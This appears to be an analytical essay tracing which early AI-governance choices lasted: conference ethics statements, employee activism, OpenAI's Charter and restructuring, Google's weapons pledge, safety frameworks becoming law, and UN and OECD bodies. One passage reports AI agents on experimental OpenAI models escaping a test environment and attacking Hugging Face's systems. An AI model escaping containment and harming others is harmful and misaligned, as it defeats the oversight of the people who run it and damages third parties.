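*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. About 10 per cent of authors effectively opted out, including 25 per cent in theory and 1 per cent in research on the social aspects of machine learning.

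Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, but the result is unsurprising because authors who want a paper accepted have little reason to dwell on the harm it might do. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) cites research that found authors were confused about how reviewers would assess the statements.

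NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year and introduced a checklist instead. Its organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors now had to answer many questions about good research practice, including whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Some questions were much more specific. For example, authors who employed online workers had to give the estimated hourly wage (*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, 2023), which a reviewer can check more easily than a prediction about society.

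The checklist has lasted, and by 2025 the organisers were rejecting papers without one before review, according to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025). The version in *ARA* (2026) still includes a question about positive and negative impacts. That question was central to the original requirement, which lasted only a year, and has now been in use for at least six years.

The requirement persists only in a weak form, since authors can satisfy it with a "yes" and a sentence or two of explanation. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) complains that the long checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy and does not reach readers. Authors must publish the checklist with the final paper, but it comes after the references, where few people are likely to look. Some researchers did examine the risks of their work carefully in their 2020 statements, so the requirement may have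 changed how a minority of them think, but this does not show that anyone abandoned or redesigned a project because of it.

A conference also has no power over research that isn't submitted to it. In 2020, more than a third of NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, so the rule reached many company researchers. But the more frontier research a company keeps secret, the fewer of these questions it has to answer.

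### Employees and experts as activists

Researchers can also influence AI by refusing to work on it. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examined how researchers and technology workers had influenced companies and governments since 2013. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. Also in spring 2018, 50 researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected it of helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. The university soon said it would not work on such weapons.

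Belfield offered two explanations for these successes. The first was that AI researchers form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a common policy aim. Such groups tend to be persuasive when an issue is prominent but uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. Acting early also helps. Like Stix and Maas, Belfield thought the window for influence might be shrinking, though he did not expect it to close.

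The second explanation was bargaining power. AI companies depended on specialists who were hard to replace and could credibly threaten to leave. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Companies such as Google also had to worry about their public reputation.

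Influence that came from unity would fade as the field grew and its members began to disagree, while influence that came from scarcity would fade as universities trained more specialists, unless demand grew just as fast. Belfield expected the supply of specialists to rise. He did not know whether newcomers would share the values of people who had attended the same small conferences for years, but he thought university courses in AI ethics might make the next generation more engaged.

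Belfield also compared the employees to a player with a veto, because military work at the leading companies required the agreement of the government, the managers and the staff. In 2018 the staff refused. By 2026 some of Google's staff still objected to military work, but they could no longer prevent it. Google signed a new deal with the Pentagon that year, and Transformer reported that the deal surprised and enraged some employees. It's impossible to tell from one deal whether employees had become easier to replace, less united or less well informed about their managers' plans.

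Staff at the frontier companies still argue about safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates and reported that many employees doubted their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others thought companies should stop training new ones. These concerns go well beyond those of 2019, because a model can be dangerous even if it stays inside a company. But the debate does not show that employees can determine its outcome, and Belfield had already warned that non-disclosure agreements make it hard for them to raise concerns publicly.

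### Dafoe's case for training people

If rules become outdated and employees lose their leverage, the most durable result of early work may be people who know the subject, as Dafoe argued in September 2020. In his 2018 agenda he wanted to embed principles for governing advanced AI early, but by 2020 he predicted that any attempt to write a plan for the international control of AI many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". He still thought planning was worthwhile, because the people who do it learn things they can use when circumstances change.

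Dafoe described this with a two-stage "asset-decision model". Research first produces assets, including technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers, professional connections and a shared understanding of the risks. These assets then help someone such as a chief executive, diplomat or head of state to make an important decision well.

Suppose a student writes a thesis in 2020 on how inspectors could check what a data centre is doing. By 2030 the hardware has changed and the thesis is useless. But the student has become an expert whom officials trust, and when two governments start to negotiate over inspections, one of them asks for her help. The thesis was a failure according to what Dafoe calls the product model, under which the value of research lies in its written answers, but it was worthwhile according to the field-building model he prefers.

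He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written answers. He gave no calculation for this personal judgement, and he had an interest in the conclusion because he directed a research centre that trained such people. He expected the proportion to change, because written answers become more valuable when a problem is urgent and well defined, for instance when somebody has to draft the constitution of a new institution.

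Dafoe's main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the danger of an arms race. But nobody in 1913 could have written a usable plan, because the negotiations depended on relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, espionage, the technical details of producing a bomb and the rules of the new United Nations.

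Proposals for international control of nuclear weapons also depended on individuals. The most serious American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, altered it and, in Dafoe's view, argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that experts need to be ready to adapt their knowledge and need the trust of the people "in the room".

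The example supports his doubts about detailed plans better than it supports early training. Oppenheimer and Bush gained their authority from wartime science, including the bomb project itself, not from earlier work on arms control. This suggests that the most influential experts on advanced AI may be the people who build it, even if others trained in governance beforehand. International control also failed despite the experts' talent and access.

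Careers since 2020 give some support to Dafoe. When governments suddenly wanted expertise on frontier AI, they hired some of the people who had been working on it for years. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019, joined the White House in 2021. Jade Leung, who analysed the main groups in AI in 2018, worked on AI governance at Oxford and then at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

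These are prominent individuals, so they don't show what share of the institutes' staff had similar backgrounds. Without this group, governments would have hired other people. The early investment made a difference only if those people would have known less, arrived later or given worse advice. That seems likely, since few people studied the governance of advanced AI in 2018, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

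Connections between researchers and companies had an effect sooner. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, had come to OpenAI from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he had led a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. Dafoe, who worked at the same institute, commented on a draft of the announcement. Within about a year of the report, OpenAI was considering academics' concern about misuse when deciding what to publish. Oxford closed the institute in 2024, but many of its former researchers still work on AI governance elsewhere.

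People, unlike rules, can apply what they know to systems that nobody foresaw. Fowler and Hall's finding about elections also suggests that a choice can last for decades when particular people stay in their jobs. But people choose for themselves how to use their training. Clark and the Amodeis helped write OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2, then helped found a company that built and withheld a far more dangerous model.

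## Company promises and corporate structure

Staff leave or change their minds, so founders sometimes try to preserve a company's values in writing. They can publish promises or build them into the company's legal structure. Around 2018, OpenAI did both, while Google only published promises.

A company's promise is more likely to last if someone outside management can block changes to it. Legal form can give someone that power. For example, the directors of an American charity must serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue them if they don't. Employees also have some power, since they may have joined because of the promise and may leave if managers break it. Reputation is a weaker safeguard, because customers and journalists can complain about a decision but can't reverse it. The strongest safeguard is a law that requires what the company promised, because the company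 can't repeal a law on its own.

Competition makes companies less likely to keep their promises over time. A promise that is easy to keep while a company leads may become much harder to keep once rivals catch up. New investors add to the pressure because they want a return on their money.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. AI is so expensive to develop that the companies keep needing more money. In June 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has also filed, and disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque is right that the companies are under pressure to put financial interest first,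 but OpenAI's history suggests that a company's legal structure can still limit how far it goes in that direction.

### OpenAI's Charter and the cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reviewed its filings and found that the earliest described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a list of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it wanted to avoid a race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even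 chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

This stop-and-assist clause was unusually specific for 2018, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. A company that considers itself the most careful developer may never decide that a rival qualifies.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped its investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, still presented the stop-and-assist clause and the cap as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

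On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, could not outvote them, and neither could any other investor. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also had shares they hoped to sell in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

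A law firm that later investigated the dismissal for OpenAI found that concerns about product safety had not prompted it, so the crisis doesn't show whether the board would have stopped a dangerous product. But it does show that a legal right to overrule managers has little force when the staff side with the managers. Google's employees had used their bargaining power against a military contract in 2018, and OpenAI's employees used the same power to defeat the board whose job was to protect the company's mission.

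### What survived the restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened in OpenAI's restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". OpenAI dropped its original plan in May 2025 and completed a different one that October. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and neither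 side can end it without the other's written consent.

| Promise | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | 2015, extended to the subsidiary in 2019 | Binding in a narrower form: the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release |
| The mission comes before profit | 2018 | Binding on directors for safety and security decisions, but not for the rest of the business |
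| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project close to AGI and assist it | 2018 | Still published, but hard to enforce |
| Investors' returns have a cap | 2019 | Dropped in 2025 |
| The nonprofit alone governs AGI | After 2019 | Dropped in 2025 |

The stop-and-assist clause is the most doubtful of these. California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to pursue its mission. Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the original plan, reports in its critical *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the group also points out that the clause is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees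 to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but rewriting the Charter isn't one of them.

OpenAI has since published another set of principles, though the Charter was still on its website in August 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out the Charter's promise to stop competing. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also reserved the right to change the principles and promised to explain when and why OpenAI did so.

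Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use the powers it kept. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. It arguably tried once, in 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive for lack of candour. A stronger reason for doubt is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. By October 2026, only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors had no seat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. One of them is Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the American institute, who joined in September.

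OpenAI's restructuring provides unusually good evidence about whether the outcome could have turned out differently, because OpenAI had published what it wanted to do. Without the attorneys general, the nonprofit would probably have lost its control over safety decisions, and OpenAI would have had no duty to keep the Charter. The attorneys general could demand these terms only because OpenAI's founders had chosen to set up a charity in 2015. The cap on profits and the Charter both came later, in 2018–2020. The cap is gone, and the Charter survives mainly because the attorneys general, whose power came from the 2015 choice, insisted on it.

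### Google's AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven. Besides seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, it listed four kinds of AI that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
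- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The pledge had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

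On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the document and removed the whole list. The new version commits Google to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", so part of the old list survives as a general aim, but it does not rule out weapons or surveillance. In a blog post explaining the change, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

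OpenAI had already removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and by the end of that year Anthropic and Meta were also making their models available for American defence work. Refusing such work had lost Google one contract in 2018, but now it could have kept the company out of a growing market that its rivals were entering.

Google did not need any outsider's approval to drop its weapons pledge. It is an ordinary for-profit company, so no attorney general could object on behalf of humanity, and its employees no longer had the leverage they had in 2018. The pledge had met the other conditions well. Google could easily have never made it, since it followed a staff revolt, and it became more relevant as AI improved. But it failed the condition of persistence, because Google dropped it after six years and eight months.

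### From voluntary safety frameworks to law

The promises that became law came later. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic called it the Responsible Scaling Policy and built it from if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter protection against misuse and theft, and pause if it couldn't do so in time.

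OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. More companies signed later, but Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that only twelve had frameworks by March 2026, so several signatories had not kept even the promise to publish one.

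Lawmakers then made parts of this practice compulsory. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025. If developers of the most capable models sign it, they must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and go ahead only if the risk is below that level. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

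California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar requirements from January 2027 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

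The American laws let each company decide most of what its framework says. Neither state requires a developer to pause, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill that became law was much closer to what leading companies already did, and Anthropic endorsed it. Companies' existing practices probably made the law easier to pass, but they also limited what it required.

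The frameworks clearly influenced the laws. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules, and Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped for this from the start. It's less clear that the laws depended on Anthropic's decision in particular. The British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so similar documents might have appeared anyway.

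### How companies rewrote their frameworks

The companies were changing their frameworks while legislators were copying them. Anthropic's (2026) version history lists nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026, five of them from 2026.

The largest change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, which dropped the company's implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse remain a firm commitment, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation to the industry.

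Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

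The old promise was never as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund pointed to a footnote in the 2023 version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025. Williams and Freund concluded that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, though they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

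A company can also act more cautiously than its written policy requires. Nine months after the rewrite, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But outsiders could not have relied on the delay in advance, and Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

OpenAI's framework affected how the company handled a dangerous model even while the company was rewriting it. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*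 that OpenAI was revising the framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

Courts may also enforce some voluntary promises. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If California wins, companies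 will have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

### Why the later promises got further

The frameworks went from a company's website into law in about two years. This supports the mechanism that Cihon and others described, in which a voluntary practice spreads among companies and governments then adopt it. California's duty to publish and follow a framework will remain even if every company abandons the policy that inspired it. A voluntary promise therefore only has to last until a legislature copies it, rather than until transformative AI arrives.

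But the same history is evidence against 2018–2020 being the decisive period. When legislators were ready to write laws, they copied existing practices, which were two years old rather than seven. Someone who had ignored company promises until 2023 could still have influenced all three sets of rules.

The earlier period contributed more through its people than through its texts. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI when it published the Charter, and later led the company that wrote the first safety framework. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, helped develop the idea behind that framework. These careers fit Dafoe's view that early work is useful mainly through the people it trains, although both men were technical researchers rather than governance specialists.

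Better compliance by companies does not explain the frameworks' success either. Anthropic's implied promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, while Google's weapons pledge lasted almost three times as long without any legislature making it law.

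## International bodies and agreements

Company promises and national laws do not cover developers in countries that have neither. In 2018 several governments began looking for international arrangements, and researchers asked whether a single organisation should run them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for an answer in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. Cihon also argued for early work on standards, and Maas co-wrote the argument about a closing window.

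### One body or many

Centralisation, in their definition, is the degree to which a single global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it. Environmental policy is much more fragmented, with hundreds of treaties that differ in membership, scope and rules. A central body for AI could be limited to dangerous uses such as cyberwarfare, or to computing hardware.

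The first of two considerations favouring centralisation is political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures because they feared a clash with WTO rules, so the WTO influences policy well outside its own field. No environmental body has comparable authority, and the results can be perverse. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until they adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 (Cihon and colleagues misdate it to 2015).

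The HFC case is also an example of an early choice that did harm for almost thirty years because the people who made it were working on a different problem. But governments remedied it by amending the Montreal Protocol itself. They were able to convert an ozone treaty into a climate treaty because it already had members, meetings and a working procedure.

Cost is the other argument for having fewer forums. Each forum needs its own staff, and participants have to send people to its meetings, which rich governments can afford more easily than poor ones or civil society groups. By 2020, AI meetings in different parts of the world were already taking place at the same time, and each organisation needed machine-learning experts, who were scarce.

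The main argument against centralisation is that it is slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and a little over seven more to enter into force (the paper says eight). In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later negotiators also had to settle rules on services and intellectual property. Still, a negotiation of that length ending in November 2026 would have begun in April 2019, two months after GPT-2 was announced.

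Central bodies can also struggle to adapt. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its own procedures in the 1990s. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful companies may do just as well when there are many institutions, since they can afford to send someone to each. Agreements also face a trade-off between broad membership and strong obligations. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations weak so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

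Fragmentation also lets countries choose the forum that suits them, which can break a deadlock or help them avoid strict rules. Separate bodies may learn to coordinate by themselves, but this can be slow. GATT and many smaller trade agreements took decades to come together in the WTO.

Cihon and colleagues warned that governments might create a poorly designed central body and then be unable to replace it, which could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A weak institution can take the place of a better one, and a public failure can discredit later proposals. Gray found many "zombie" organisations, which suggests that the worry is realistic. Cihon and colleagues recommended flexible designs, with regular renegotiation or expiry dates, and advised governments to monitor the existing fragmented system before deciding whether to centralise.

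The paper also gives some evidence that choices carry over from one agreement to the next. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol borrowed the idea of national targets and timetables from an earlier convention on air pollution. Kyoto's negotiators then borrowed it from Montreal, and most countries still frame their pledges under the Paris Agreement this way. These examples were chosen to illustrate a point, so they show that such borrowing happens but not how often. They also concern the form of an agreement more than its strength, since countries kept the targets and timetables while the obligation to meet them weakened.

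### From a proposed panel to a part of the OECD

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists summarise research for governments. The United States vetoed the plan in the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD.

Fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The United States was one of the founders. Members committed to the values in the OECD's AI Principles of May 2019, and expert groups worked on practical projects.

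GPAI was a separate organisation for four years before it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, forming what the OECD (2024) called an "integrated partnership" of 44 countries. GPAI kept its name and its expert centres in France, Canada and Japan, but the merger put it under the OECD's rules of procedure. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. That month GPAI's council of ministers and other senior representatives met in New Delhi alongside a summit from a newer and larger series on AI. China, which has some of the leading AI developers, has never been a member.

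The OECD's AI Principles have done better than the partnership, and several laws now use their definition of an AI system. Under them, AI should respect human rights and be transparent, robust, secure and safe, and someone should be accountable when it is not. According to the OECD, within a month of their adoption they became the basis for the AI principles of the G20, which includes China and Russia. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

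Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, offers a less flattering reason for this success. The OECD, GPAI and UNESCO all focused on agreeing on principles and non-binding recommendations. The United States, Brazil, Turkey and the EU's members have all signed the OECD's text, yet their national rules differ widely. Governments have little reason to leave an agreement that requires almost nothing of them, so its survival is weak evidence of influence.

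The stronger evidence is the OECD's work since it set out general AI principles in 2019. In 2023 the G7 wrote a new code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, through its Hiroshima process. The OECD now runs the code's reporting system, in which developers describe how they manage risks, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* analyses reports under the second version of the system. But reporting is voluntary, and the G7 had to write the code first. The G7 might also have chosen the OECD without the 2019 Principles, because governments had long used the organisation for similar work.

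### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, are older than any of these bodies. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its members held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal group, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons.

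The CCW's members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. When Cihon and colleagues wrote, frustrated campaigners were already threatening to take the issue elsewhere, as had happened with landmines. After talks under the CCW failed to produce a landmine ban in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. China, Russia and the United States have not joined it.

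Most governments stayed with the CCW for autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules, and a review conference that November was the last realistic chance to meet it. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting the negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

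Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the draft text through the final days. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger outcome, but the sequence of drafts is informative regardless of that aim. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all of its operative parts. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft no longer included them.

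The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favourably. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Other governments also had doubts. Turkey, for example, said the expert group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement, according to a United Nations transcript of comments on the group's final report.

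The CCW talks are the clearest international case of an early choice that constrained later ones. Governments took the issue to a forum with a consensus rule, and more than a decade later that rule let a few countries block what most others wanted. The case also fits the warning about weak institutions that stand in the way of better ones, because while the talks continued, governments had a reason not to start again elsewhere.

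It is less clear how much harm the choice of forum did. If most countries had left the CCW in 2019, they might have a treaty by now, but Russia and the United States would probably have stayed out of it, as they did with landmines. Such a treaty could still affect what its members buy and build, but it would not directly restrain the countries with the most advanced weapons. The major military powers and everyone else would disagree in any forum, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledged that the underlying problem might be geopolitics rather than structure.

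### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two more bodies, which its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups that lasts up to two days. Neither body can make rules or deal with military AI.

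The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the panel published a preliminary report in time for the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and the next meeting will be in New York in May 2027.

The resolution traces both bodies to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, and does not mention GPAI or the OECD Principles. The United Nations describes the panel as the first global scientific body on AI. The Compact came out of a series of UN proposals that began with the 2019 report of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres had appointed in 2018. Kemp, Cihon and Maas were among the researchers who sent the 2018 panel a proposal for international AI governance.

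The new scientific panel nevertheless looks a lot like the one Canada and France wanted in 2018, but their proposal need not have led to it. Schiff compares three models for a world AI organisation: a shared research laboratory, an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and an expert panel like the IPCC. The expert panel has gained the most support. French and Canadian officials in 2018 and UN diplomats in 2025 could both have taken the idea from the IPCC, which dates from 1988. If so, the early choice that lasted was one about climate science.

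One of the panel's two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides some continuity with GPAI, having co-chaired its working group on responsible AI when it began in 2020. But he is one of the best-known researchers in the field and would have been an obvious candidate without that experience.

The American veto of 2019 may have mattered more than anything governments set up that year. A panel that began work then could have published several reports before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which Schiff says largely blindsided policymakers. Nobody knows whether the reports would have anticipated it, or whether governments would have read them. But the outcome was open, since other G7 members supported the plan and it failed because one country objected.

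The UN bodies have so little power that they are unlikely, at least for now, to become the bad central institution that Cihon and colleagues feared. The General Assembly may also decide whether to continue their terms of reference when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Such a review resembles the regular renegotiation that the 2020 paper recommended. The remaining danger is that governments treat an annual report and a two-day meeting as sufficient and put off anything stronger.

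### Countries that were absent when others set the rules

Few African countries took part in the early forums. The OECD, whose members wrote the 2019 Principles, has no African members, and Senegal was the only African country among the 44 in the merged partnership. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, argue that this kind of absence puts countries at a lasting disadvantage. They write that countries that engage early are more likely to influence the rules, while those that wait may end up with "governance dependency", in which rules from elsewhere shape their AI systems without reflecting their needs.

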